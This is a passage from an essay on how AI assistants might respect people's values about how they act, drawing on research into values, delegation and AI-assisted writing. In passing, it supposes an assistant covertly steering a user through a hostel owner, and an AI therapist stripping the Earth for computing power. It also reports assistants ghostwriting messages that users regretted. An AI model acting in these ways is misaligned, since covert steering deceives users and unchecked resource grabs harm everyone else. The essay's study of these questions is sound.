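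Such offers put Edelman's clone question into practice, and they give the person a real choice. A refusal still needs interpreting, because the person may distrust the machine or think its coffee tastes worse. A companion note from Meaning Labs raises the possibility that someone makes coffee only to please their boss, in which case they might refuse because they want the boss to see them do it. Acceptance can mislead too, because a tired person may agree to something they wouldn't have asked for. Ruth's assistant could have learned a good deal from her answer when it offered to send the neighbour, but the offer also tempted her to break her word. The evidence that offers can be used to tell A from B is mainly the arithmetic and Edelman's report that the clone question usually agrees with his other tests.

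Asking a person why they do something can settle questions that no offer would. Van Roy suggests that the story of King Midas could have ended well if the genie had asked whether he wanted even his food to turn to gold. He recommends that systems ask whenever uncertainty about the reward creates a large risk. Ashkinaze and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the answers would help. Models that did badly at inferring a user's value were highly accurate when the prompt stated which values the options expressed. An assistant that knows Leo wants to decide on the day may therefore do much better than one that has to infer this from his guesthouses, even if the second is instructed to look for his deeper values.

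An assistant can also check people's answers against their choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learner faces less ambiguity with two sources of data than with either alone if each source rules out something the other doesn't. If the coffee drinker says he loves grinding his own beans but buys ground coffee every week, his assistant has a good reason to ask him again.

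## Evidence on whether people value how they act apart from the result

Ruth, Leo and the man with the Moka pot are imaginary. If real people rarely cared how they acted once the result was settled, an assistant could record only their goals and lose very little. Psychologists have studied whether people do care by asking them to rate lists of values, and economists have studied it by offering people money to let someone else decide.

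### Rokeach's two lists

In a 1973 survey, Milton Rokeach gave people two lists of 18 values each: one of preferred end-states, such as family security, inner harmony and an exciting life, and one of preferred modes of conduct, such as being helpful, responsible or logical. Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues (2023) used both lists in *Examining the Values Reflected by Children during AI Problem Formulation* to sort the values they saw in machines that five children had imagined.

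Rokeach called the modes of conduct "instrumental values". The label is confusing, because someone can rate honesty highly without wanting it as a means to anything. Ruth's dutifulness would go with the modes of conduct and her father's company with the end-states. Leo is harder to place, because "an exciting life" is an end-state on Rokeach's lists, but for Leo the excitement is in how he travels.

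### Why Schwartz gave up the division

Shalom Schwartz began with Rokeach's division and later dropped it. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he analysed ratings from 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries, collected between 1988 and 1993. All but 14 of the samples were schoolteachers or university students. Each person rated 56 values as guiding principles in their life, from −1 for a value they opposed to 7 for one of supreme importance. The first 30 values were phrased as nouns, like Rokeach's end-states, and the other 26 as adjectives, like his modes of conduct.

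For each sample, Schwartz mapped the values as points, with two points close together if people who rated one value highly tended to rate the other highly too. The values grouped by motive, into ten types such as benevolence, security and stimulation. Schwartz found no sign that the adjectives and nouns gathered in separate parts of the map, as they should have if modes of conduct were a distinct kind of value. "Helpful" and "honest", from the list of adjectives, usually fell in the same region as "true friendship", from the list of nouns. In 98% of the samples, at least eight of the ten types either had their own region or shared one with a type that Schwartz had expected to be next to them.

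Earlier data had supported Rokeach. *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990) reported a difference between instrumental and terminal values in every sample. Schwartz came to think that the questionnaire's layout had produced this result, as he explained in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992). If people rate one list a little more generously than the other, all the values on that list will seem to belong together. In the newer survey, people read through each list and rated their most and least important values before the rest, which kept their use of the scale consistent.

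In 1989, Weishut tested the effect of wording more directly by asking 166 Israeli teachers to rate 89 values, 16 of which appeared as both a noun and an adjective. The teachers rated the two versions as almost equally important, and both versions related to other values and attitudes in much the same way.

Schwartz also argued on conceptual grounds that someone who considers it important to be helpful treats helpfulness as an end-state worth fostering. He therefore replaced Rokeach's "mode of behavior or end-state" with "goals" and defined values as desirable goals that apply across situations and guide a person's life.

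### What the ratings show about Ruth

These results count against the idea that values about how to act form a separate psychological group, and that people range from those who care about manner to those who care about results. They also mean that engineers cannot reliably tell what kind of value something is from its grammatical form.

But changing "obedient" to "obedience" doesn't make it something a neighbour could supply, because someone still has to obey. The teachers' ratings show that they read the noun and the adjective alike, as we would expect if both named the same way of acting. A test relevant to Ruth's case would have asked them to compare "my father has company on Sundays" with "I visit my father on Sundays".

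The maps don't settle that question either, because they only show which values the same people tend to hold. People who prize friendship also tend to prize being helpful, but it doesn't follow that they would be content for someone else to do the helping. Schwartz's argument about helpfulness has the same gap, because calling dutifulness a goal doesn't show that someone else could achieve it for Ruth.

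The maps are more useful for working out what kind of dutifulness Ruth has. "Responsible" fell under benevolence, or care for people one is close to, in 79% of the samples, while "obedient" fell under conformity, or restraint of impulses that might upset others or break social expectations, in 91%. Ruth could describe herself with either word, and her ratings of the neighbouring values would suggest whether she is motivated more by care for her father or by what people expect of a daughter. Leo's values would probably lie under stimulation and self-direction, on the opposite side of the map from conformity. This opposition between openness to change and conservation appeared in 96 of the 97 samples.

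All of this evidence comes from what people said about themselves in a few minutes, and they may have flattered themselves, as Edelman's interviewees may have.

### Well-being from procedures

Economists have mostly described what people want in terms of results, often in money. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, argue that people also gain or lose well-being from the processes they live and act under, whatever those processes produce. They trace this *procedural utility* to three psychological needs: to direct one's own actions, to feel capable, and to be cared for and respected by others.

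The main illustration is a 1993 study by Lind and colleagues of people whose lawsuits had gone to arbitration. The court proposed an award, and each side could accept it or go to trial. People were more likely to accept a favourable award, as an economist would predict, but whether they thought the procedure had been fair mattered much more. The litigants judged the fairness themselves, so some of them may have called the procedure fair because they were already reconciled to the result.

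Frey and colleagues accept that a broad enough definition of an outcome, like Sen's, would include procedures. But they argue that economists in practice count only results such as income, so a separate name helps them notice what they have been leaving out. They compare this to the naming of transaction costs, which were always costs but became much easier to study once economists had a term for them.

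Much of this evidence concerns how institutions and other people treat someone, so it applies more to Ruth's father than to Ruth. The neighbour would give him just as good a game of chess, but a visit from the daughter who promised to come also shows him how he stands with her. *Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005) lists activities that people value in themselves, which would include Leo's wandering, as a source of procedural utility separate from institutions and treatment by others.

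### Keeping a decision at a cost

People who insist on deciding for themselves usually expect to decide better, so their insistence alone doesn't show that they value deciding for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) used a two-part experiment to separate the two motives.

In the first part, one player, the principal, can run a risky project or hand it over to another player, the agent. Whoever runs it chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which costs points and equals the percentage chance that the project succeeds. The principal must name the lowest effort she would accept from the agent, who gets the project only if he has chosen at least that much. Her minimum should therefore be the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the project and handing it over.

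*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) gives a worked example. A principal plans an effort of 50 if she keeps a project, and will hand it to an agent only if he puts in at least 40. Keeping it gives her an even chance of 195 or 75 points. Handing it to an agent who puts in 40 gives her a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100. In the second part of the experiment, she sees the same two gambles among 20 lotteries, with no project to run and without being told where they came from. For each lottery, she states the smallest sure payment she would accept instead. Suppose she states 140 points for the first gamble and 160 for the second. She then values the second gamble 20 points more when no decision right is involved, yet by setting 40 as her minimum she had treated the two as equal in the game. This implies that the right to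 decide was worth 20 points to her.

Bartling and colleagues found that Swiss participants placed an economically meaningful value on deciding for themselves, and Ferreira and colleagues found a significant value when they repeated the experiment in France and Japan. To learn why people valued deciding, Ferreira and colleagues also varied the experiment. In one version, a computer program replaced the agent and picked its effort at random, so a principal who kept the project had no power over another person and was not avoiding another person's decision. In another version, the program decided on behalf of a person who did nothing. Comparing the versions, they found only one significant motive, self-reliance, which is the wish to carry out one's own decision. They note that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, found that independence from other people did matter.

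The method depends on people knowing exactly when they stop minding who runs a complicated project. A principal who set her minimum too high only out of caution would appear to value control.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used an easier task. Participants previewed quiz questions, some for themselves and some for a partner, and estimated how likely they and their partner each were to answer correctly. They then chose repeatedly between a bet on themselves and a bet on the partner, with $20 at stake either way. Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Based on their own estimates, they would have done so 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

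The comparison uses each person's own estimates, so overconfidence about the quiz can't explain the gap. Participants differed widely from the average, though. In the working paper of the same title, Owens and colleagues (2012) reported that the most common pattern was to pay nothing for control, while over a quarter of participants would pay something and some would pay to avoid it.

### People who would rather not choose

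In *Choosing (not) to choose*, published in June 2026, Freundt, Herz and Kopp studied how much each of 1,422 people online valued making a choice themselves. They first used ten choices between lotteries to find two that the person liked equally. They then measured how much the person would pay to pick one of the two instead of having someone else pick. Because the person liked both equally, picking couldn't get them a lottery they liked more.

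On average, people would pay 5.0% of the lotteries' expected value to choose for themselves. But only 53.8% would pay to choose, giving up 14% of the expected value on average. Another 27.1% would pay not to choose, giving up 9% on average, and the rest would pay nothing either way.

The two lotteries may not have been quite equal for everyone, in which case choosing would still have had some use. Freundt and colleagues checked this with the 49% of participants who had chosen most consistently, whose preferences they could estimate best. This group would pay 5.6% on average to choose, while any remaining advantage from choosing was less than 1% of the lotteries' value. A repeat with university students in a laboratory gave similar results.

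The amount people paid fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person's choice. They seem to have been paying partly to keep other people out of the decision, which Ferreira and colleagues had found didn't matter. The studies' designs differ too much to settle which finding is right. The disagreement matters for assistants because we don't know whether users would feel about an AI system's choice as they do about a coin toss or as they do about another person's choice.

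More than one person in four would pay to be rid of a choice, so an assistant like Leo's would misjudge many travellers if it left everyone's nights open out of respect for their autonomy. It also couldn't identify these people with a standard questionnaire. Freundt and colleagues compared what people would pay with their answers to several established questionnaires on autonomy and control, and found no relation.

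People's general views about freedom may differ from what they would pay for it. In *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025), 4,902 people in 10 countries compared sets of options as onlookers. An overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake, and most judged how free someone was by how many options they had. By that standard, an assistant that offers Leo forty hotels gives him more freedom than a stranger who tells him about one village.

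The experiments make it hard to argue that people care only about results. But they measure people's preference for making decisions themselves, and the lotteries and quiz bets they used weren't part of any participant's way of living. The decisions took seconds and the stakes were small. Leo, who has planned his travel for years around leaving his nights open, might give up far more than 5% to keep doing so, or might find after one cold night that he wouldn't. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that the value of choosing may depend heavily on what the choice is about.

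### Proper means and the middle Sundays

None of these experiments involves a promise. Maferima Touré-Tillery and Ayelet Fishbach came closer to Ruth's concerns in *The End Justifies the Means, but Only in the Middle* (2012). They found that people keep to their standards more at the beginning and end of a series of similar actions than in the middle. For instance, people who celebrated Hanukkah were more likely to light the candles on the first and last nights than on the nights in between. Their explanation is that people think first and last actions reveal more about who they are.

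If this explanation is right, people do care about proper means, but partly because acting properly affects how they see themselves. This should worry Ruth's father a little, because a promise to come every Sunday has no end date, so almost every visit falls in the middle. It also makes her lapses harder for the assistant to interpret. A learner that saw Ruth's standards slip in the second year could conclude that she had stopped caring, when she might only have stopped feeling that any one visit mattered much to how she saw herself.

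### Tasks people want to keep from AI

Surveys about automation ask people more directly what they would hand over. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after considering how much they enjoyed the work and whether they could lose their jobs. Reluctance to automate the others can have little to do with valuing how one does them, since many of the workers' worries were about whether they could trust the systems.

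Suppose four nurses say in a survey that they want to keep phoning patients' families themselves. One likes the conversations. Another thinks of herself as the kind of nurse who makes those calls. The third believes she owes the families a call from someone who was in the room, and the fourth is afraid that the hospital will employ fewer nurses once software can make the calls. A table of results would count all four as people who want to keep the task.

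The four nurses would make different choices if their circumstances changed. The nurse who fears for her job would gladly give up the calls if her employment were guaranteed. The nurse who enjoys them might give them up in a month when every call was miserable, but the one who feels she owes them would not. She might let a colleague who had also been in the room take over, which wouldn't satisfy the nurse who sees making the calls as part of who she is. Duty and identity look most like ways of living, and enjoyment can be part of one, while fear for a job is a concern about an end-state. An assistant that noted only "wants to make the calls herself" would help the other three nurses for the time being but miss what the frightened nurse needs.

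Even when a survey asks for reasons, respondents have to imagine a system they may never have used. Their answers are better evidence of what they would object to today than of what they would miss once they used such a system.

### What users tell an assistant

Conversations with an AI assistant show which values people bring up without being given a list by a researcher. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) analysed 308,210 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025, excluding those that were mainly about facts. A language model labelled the values that users expressed and found 2,483 different ones.

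| Value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% |
| Efficiency | 2.6% |
| Clarity | 2.2% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% |
| Directness | 1.5% |
| Thoroughness | 1.5% |
| Clear communication | 1.4% |
| Accuracy | 1.4% |
| Simplicity | 1.3% |
| Precision | 1.0% |

These are the ten most common. None is a condition of life such as wealth, health or family security, and every one can describe how somebody does something. A quick reading suggests that users talk to assistants far more about how people act than about end-states.

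However, most of the ten words also describe qualities that anyone would want in a piece of writing. A user who wants a clear, accurate and simple summary is describing the summary, or how the assistant should work, and may have no wish to communicate that way himself. Only four of the words easily describe a way a person might want to act: authenticity, professionalism, directness and thoroughness. Even authenticity is ambiguous. One user may be deciding whether to tell her family what she really thinks, while another wants a cover letter that doesn't sound machine-written. The published shares don't separate these two uses. End-states may also be rare in the table because the request itself already implies them, as when someone asks for help finding a flat.

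The figures are low partly because Huang and colleagues counted only values that users stated outright. To protect users' privacy, they did not infer values from what users chose or asked for. In their example, a user planning a family reunion says he wants it to strengthen family bonds and mentions that one of the places is cheaper. They would record "family bonds", but they would not infer a concern for poorer relatives from the remark about price.

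Under this rule, 54.9% of the conversations contained no user value. Many of those users presumably cared about how they acted but had no reason to mention it. If Ruth asked for help wording a message to say she would be twenty minutes late on Sunday, she would be acting on her dutifulness, but Huang and colleagues would not have recorded it.

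## What happens to a way of acting when an assistant takes over the task

Suppose Ruth's assistant has inferred, without her telling it, how much she cares about keeping her word, and its model of her is accurate in every detail. The assistant can still undermine that value by acting on the model.

Ruth has promised to write her father a card for his eightieth birthday on Thursday. Her assistant drafts a warm message in her usual phrasing, with a joke about his chess, and reminds her to approve it. On the bus, she taps a button to approve the draft, and a printing service posts the card. It arrives on time, but Ruth has only approved a card she had promised to write.

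Leo likes to travel without knowing where he will sleep, so his assistant books four nights in villages he has never heard of. Each morning at breakfast, it tells him where he will stay that night. Leo is surprised every time, but he no longer chooses where to stay.

### What a reminder leaves to Ruth

The reminder is harder to judge than the card. In *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Pettit argues that a friend's disposition must be "resilient enough to survive situational shifts" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). This seems at first to count against the reminder, because if Ruth would have forgotten the card without her phone, her father can count on her only while her phone is working.

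Forgetful people who care about their promises write them down. If Ruth asked for a reminder when she promised to send her father cards, the reminder is part of how she keeps her word, and she would have used a paper diary if she had no phone. Suppose instead that the assistant finds promises in her messages and prompts her about each one, with the same wording. Her father still gets his cards, but Ruth may gradually stop keeping track of what she has promised.

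### Elster on states that people can't aim at

Leo's itinerary raises a different problem. *States That Are Essentially By-Products* (Elster, 1983) describes mental and social states that come about only as by-products of actions people take for other ends. Trying to produce such a state prevents it. Spontaneity is one of Elster's examples. If Leo stops at a junction and asks which road a spontaneous traveller would take, he is following a standard rather than acting spontaneously, whichever road he chooses.

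Many of these states are worth having, so people are tempted to aim at them. Elster called this the moral fallacy of by-products, and his article *States that are Essentially by-products* describes such attempts as an "excess of will". The intellectual fallacy is to see such a state in someone and explain it as the result of an action designed to produce it. Engineers could build this mistake into Leo's assistant. If his three best evenings all followed an unplanned detour, the software might schedule detours to produce more good evenings.

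Elster's argument allows for earlier arrangements, so it does not condemn Leo for keeping his nights unbooked in order to be spontaneous. He makes that decision weeks before the trip, and on the road he is thinking about the dance, not about being spontaneous. Similarly, trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake, but they can still draw the curtains and skip the late coffee. An assistant can help with such arrangements by keeping Leo's options open without planning what he does with them.

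This argument doesn't fully explain what is wrong with the itinerary. Elster's core case is a person trying to produce a state in himself. Here the assistant does the trying, so Leo could enjoy his mornings without being self-conscious. *Freedom's Spontaneity* (Gingerich, 2018) explains the rest. It describes an experience of *spontaneous freedom*, in which people feel that their actions come from themselves but haven't been settled in advance by their own plans and decisions or by those of other agents. The assistant's bookings settle Leo's route in advance as firmly as his own would have.

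In *Feeling Free*, Morgan (2024) replies that Gingerich's examples show people feeling ordinary freedom, not a separate kind. The itinerary does badly on either account because it gives Leo no choices to feel free about.

The assistant could also hide its plan, perhaps by arranging for a hostel owner to recommend the next village as if by chance. Leo would feel free until he found out, and then he would probably feel cheated. This suggests that he wants his evenings to be open, not just to seem open.

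Gingerich thinks some practices can predictably give people this experience, even though nobody can bring it about at will. His main example is games. Someone else writes the rules, but people play because they want to and choose their own moves. Leo's assistant could suggest a game in which he takes the first bus after ten and asks the driver where to eat. He could stop whenever he liked, and neither he nor the assistant would know where he would end up.

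### Four kinds of help

An assistant can do the act for the person, do it in the person's style, prepare the conditions for the person to do it, or not get involved. Suppose that on Monday Ruth asks for help with the card, and Leo asks for help with the four days before his ferry.

| Kind of help | Ruth's card | Leo's four days |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the act | Orders a card with a printed verse and has it delivered | Books the rooms and the buses between them |
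| Doing it in the person's style | Writes the message as Ruth would, with the joke about chess | Picks villages Leo would love and reveals one each morning |
| Preparing conditions | Orders a blank card, checks the last post and keeps Tuesday evening free | Checks the ferry and the last buses, and warns him that a festival has filled one town |
| Staying out | Leaves the card to her | Leaves the four days to him |

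An assistant can harmlessly do any part of a task where the person's way of acting isn't at stake. Ruth promised to write, not to shop, so the assistant can buy the card and the stamp. Leo would be glad to have it buy him a ferry ticket. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* contrasts technologies that augment people, such as the abacus, with those that replace them, such as the autopilot that leaves a pilot to supervise. But the amount of work an assistant takes over is a poor guide to what Ruth loses. It can do all the shopping without affecting anything she cares about, but if it writes even one sentence for her to copy out, it has done part of what she promised to do.

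An assistant may imitate a person's style because doing so fits every entry in an accurate model of that person. The imitation reproduces what Ruth would have written, but not the thinking that would have led her to write it. Her father will take the joke about his chess as a sign that she sat down and thought about him, so the imitation misleads him in a way that a printed verse would not. It would be different if Ruth told the assistant what she wanted to say and it helped her with the wording. For someone who finds writing very hard, that may be the only way to keep such a promise.

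Preparing conditions suits both of them better, though it can turn into deciding for them. If Leo's assistant knows of thirty villages and mentions only the three it expects him to like, it has already made most of the choice. It would do better to warn him about what could strand him, such as missing the last bus, and let him hear about villages from the people he meets.

Staying out can also leave people worse off. If Ruth forgets the card, she will regret the broken promise far more than she would have resented a reminder, and if Leo misses a weekly ferry, he loses seven days. A sensible assistant would probably mix the kinds of help. For Ruth, it would order the blank card, keep Tuesday evening free, and offer a draft only if she asked for one.

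### Support practices

Preparing the conditions for someone else's activity is a skill with its own standards. In his essay for The Gradient, Grietzer calls this a *support practice*. One of his examples is a good couples' therapist, whose work is closely tied to the couple's relationship but is a different activity. She may help one partner find a way to apologize, but she can't make the apology herself. Grietzer also lists coaching, acquiring resources, maintaining a suitable environment and designing technology. Each has its own role morality, meaning the duties that come with that way of helping.

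A role also limits the actions a helper considers. Suppose Ruth's assistant considers only actions that count as supporting her, such as clearing an evening or finding an address. It can then choose whichever works best, with much less risk that it will hide a friend's invitation from her. Grietzer hopes a theory of support practices will define these limits, but he doesn't yet have one. An assistant would need it most in borderline cases, such as writing a rough draft for Ruth to tear up and replace, which could count as coaching or as doing the job for her.

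Grietzer raises a more serious difficulty himself. An AI marriage therapist could treat a couple on Mars with perfect tact while stripping the Earth for computing power to treat them even better. Nothing in its role towards the couple forbids this. Giving the AI the job of supporting human flourishing as a whole would bring everyone into its care, but Grietzer doubts that the idea of a practice still makes sense on that scale. He relies instead on kindness, honesty and the other adverbial practices to protect everyone else.

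The difficulty also arises on a small scale. Leo's assistant could keep his evenings open by reserving a refundable room in each of five villages and cancelling four of them at dusk. Leo would keep all his options, but travellers who arrived at noon would find the guesthouses full.

### The case for handing things over

Most delegation doesn't threaten anyone's way of living. Leo doesn't want to be spontaneous about filing his tax return, and Ruth feels no duty to compare her father's electricity tariffs by hand. Workers tell researchers they want to automate many of their tasks, and some people in experiments pay to avoid making a choice. An assistant that kept asking Ruth whether she'd rather do things herself would soon exhaust her.

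Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill isn't necessarily a loss of power over one's life. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less able to live by their values. Deferring to others can also be fine, as when children follow their parents' guidance. Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* only to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions are out of line with their values.

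This definition excludes most delegation but can still include the card. If Ruth values writing to her father herself, letting the assistant write the card conflicts with her values, however good the words are. Navigating by the stars could matter in the same way to a sailor who went to sea to do it. Edelman's question about handing the task to a clone is useful because whether delegation is harmless depends on the person as well as the task.

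### What AI help does to people's writing

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five of them, chosen at random, could use a chatbot however they liked, while the other 45 worked without one. About half of the 55 either didn't use the chatbot or used it lightly, for instance to look things up or get advice. The rest relied on it for much of their text.

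These heavy users rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than people without a chatbot rated theirs. But they were about as satisfied with the result and reported struggling about as much with the writing. Light users' ratings were similar to those of people without a chatbot.

The question about voice comes closest to measuring manner, because it asks whether people felt they had written in their own way. The other main findings concern output. A language model judged whether each essay took a side, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users. Heavy users' essays also had about half as many pronouns. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so these comparisons don't show that heavy use caused the differences. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let a chatbot write for them.

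Abdulhai and colleagues also tested more modest help. They used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Three models revised the essays using the expert comments the students had received. The students' own revisions changed the meaning a little, in various directions. The models changed it more and moved the essays in a common direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. When told to make minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31–56%. In one essay, a model asked to correct the grammar deleted the word "perhaps" from a student's suggestion that America was not ready for self-driving cars.

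This part of the study measured only text and used small models. Larger or newer models may stay closer to the original. Still, the result suggests that even if Ruth writes the card herself and asks her assistant only to tidy it, she could get back a message with fewer traces of her and her father.

Her father might prefer that version. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared more than 37,000 papers on language technology from the two years before and the two years after ChatGPT's release. It also compared 3,000 passages written by people with AI-improved versions. The AI-modified texts had longer words and a less varied vocabulary, but readers in a pilot study found the improved passages more understandable and exciting. These findings concern the finished texts, and a reader's enjoyment of a text doesn't show how its author worked.

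Ruth might also sign the card without feeling that it was hers. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites earlier research on an "AI-Ghostwriter effect", in which people declared themselves the authors of text they did not feel they owned. This finding is more directly relevant to manner because it distinguishes putting one's name to a text from regarding it as one's own work.

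The evidence on effort and skill is harder to interpret. Heavy users in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues reported no less struggle, but the paper cites a longitudinal study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) that linked AI use to reduced cognitive activity. This could mean that people lost a way of working they valued, or only that they were spared a chore. The paper also cites Picton and colleagues (2025), who found that students who had enjoyed writing before they used AI tended to add their own thinking to its output, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt its text wholesale. If this holds more widely, the people who hand over the most writing to AI may often be those who would miss it least.

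### What people hand over in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for loss of agency in ordinary use by having Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Because a transcript seldom reveals a user's values, the ratings mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For actions, they measured how far users handed over decisions or actions that involved their values.

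The most common form of severe potential, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The case for delegation is therefore strong for most of what people ask an assistant to do, and weakest for requests like Ruth's.

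When users handed over an action, the assistant most often wrote a complete script, and the most common subject was a personal relationship. For some users, it wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and often regretted it immediately. The summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me". Signs that users had actually acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations, or about one in 5,500.

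This study measures people's way of acting more directly than the text comparisons do, because it covers who made the decisions and how some users felt about having acted that way. But it captures regret only when users express it in the same conversation, so Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound. Their check on the ratings was also lenient. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a model could pass while confusing mild cases with moderate ones, and the 8% figure depends on that distinction.

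Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential seemed to become more common over that period, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trained an assistant on such ratings could easily teach it to write Ruth's card for her. She would gratefully approve the draft, and might not mind until her father rang to thank her for a joke the assistant had written.

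## Which of a person's ways an assistant should model when they change or were imposed

Suppose Ruth is dutiful because, when she was a child, her mother stopped speaking to her for days whenever she let someone down. Ruth might reject this training if she thought about it. Suppose also that Leo, who is spontaneous, missed a close friend's wedding because he was still wandering. He now wants to become someone people can rely on, but he is still late for almost everything.

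An assistant could model how a person acts, how they wish to act, or how they would wish to act after careful reflection. Leo doesn't act the way he wishes to. Ruth does, but she might give up both the behavior and the wish if she reflected.

### Following how people act now

An assistant that goes by how a person acts now avoids paternalism. Ruth visits her father every Sunday, and the assistant has no obvious right to discount those visits because of how she was raised.

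But an assistant that adapts to a habit can entrench it. If Leo usually arrives forty minutes late, his assistant could tell his friends to expect him at eight whenever he promises seven. They would wait less, but Leo would no longer feel the embarrassment that was pushing him to change.

A person's present wishes can also conflict with earlier ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. She made the earlier request for this situation, so an assistant that always follows her latest wishes can't give her the help she first asked for. Such changes are one reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer the ideal of a good assistant as a target, but a good assistant would still need to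 decide which of Alice's requests to honour.

### What people would endorse on reflection

The assistant could instead follow what Ruth would value if she were calmer and better informed. *Idealizing subjectivism* is the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after improvements like these. On this view, people can be mistaken about their own values. A woman devoted to a cause might lose interest if she realized that she only wanted to impress a friend. Ruth might likewise lose interest in her Sundays if she saw how much her mother's silences had shaped them.

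In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) finds this view appealing but doubts that it can give anyone's values a single authoritative standard, because it is hard to choose the process of improvement. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who might call this brainwashing before reading the novel would call it an insight afterwards. A book that persuades readers that family duties are a trap would raise the same problem for Ruth. We can't say what a fully informed Ruth would value without deciding whether she has read it, and perhaps what she read first.

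Ruth's present attitudes may be a poor guide to which process to use, because her mother may have shaped those too. If Ruth learned that it is shameful to question a duty, she might reject any process that questioned one. Her idealized attitudes can't settle the choice either, because we would first need to know how to idealize her. Carlsmith also asks why a wish about one's desires should outrank the desires themselves. If Ruth longs to rest but wishes she didn't, she wants both to rest and to be free of that longing.

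He concludes that people partly have to create their values by choosing, and can treat their imagined better selves as advisers. If he is right, an assistant that worked out what a reflective Ruth would want and acted on it would be making a choice that belongs to her. It could still help her choose by pointing out that she has cancelled her own plans for other people six times this month and asking whether she wanted to. It could also correct plain factual errors. If Ruth thinks her father skips dinner whenever she is away, and he doesn't, almost any version of her would want to know.

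Stuart Armstrong proposes combining a person's many partial and conflicting preferences into one utility function that stays close to where they started. In Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he warns that a set of values can meet its own standards and still be arbitrarily far from the person's original ones, so he doesn't think self-consistency is enough. By default, he would add up preferences about the world. He considers preferences about one's own identity more fragile, so by default he would combine those in a way that keeps the person from losing too much of any of them.

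This distinction applies well to ways of living. Ruth wants her father to have company, which is a preference about the world, but she also wants to be dutiful and to be easygoing with her friends. If an assistant added these preferences up, it might sacrifice her easygoing side entirely for a slightly more dutiful life. Armstrong's defaults would protect both traits, although he designed them to be workable and doesn't claim they are the only correct ones.

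### Duties that other people imposed

Philosophers and economists use the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people form in response to the options they have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. As a child, Ruth couldn't refuse a duty without losing her mother's affection for days, so she may have come to want the duties she couldn't avoid.

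If that were enough to disqualify a value, very few would be left, because most people learn to keep promises from someone who had power over them. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is whether the person endorses them. This test suits people who have made the best of limited choices, but it is less reassuring about Ruth, because her endorsement of her dutifulness may have the same source as the dutifulness itself.

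Andrea Westlund's *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003) argues that a deferential person can be autonomous if she is ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. Suppose a friend asks Ruth why it has to be every Sunday. If she considers the question and explains why it matters to her, her dutifulness seems to be her own, wherever it came from. If she can only repeat that a daughter must, there is reason to doubt that it is her own. An assistant would need to allow for shyness, as in Edelman's interviews.

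Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) adds a standard that doesn't depend on the person's own view. It concerns preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions unfavourable to it, and that the person would probably change under better conditions. A weekly visit to a parent hardly qualifies, but it would be different if Ruth skipped her own medical appointments whenever a relative wanted a lift.

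Khader's standard makes it easier to justify intervening in serious cases, but someone has to judge what flourishing requires. An assistant that labelled Ruth's dutifulness "imposed" after a few remarks about her mother would be claiming an authority over her much like her mother's. In ordinary cases, it seems better for the assistant to help Ruth keep her promises without praising her for self-sacrifice, and to make it easy for her to say no to the next request.

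### Trying to become a different kind of person

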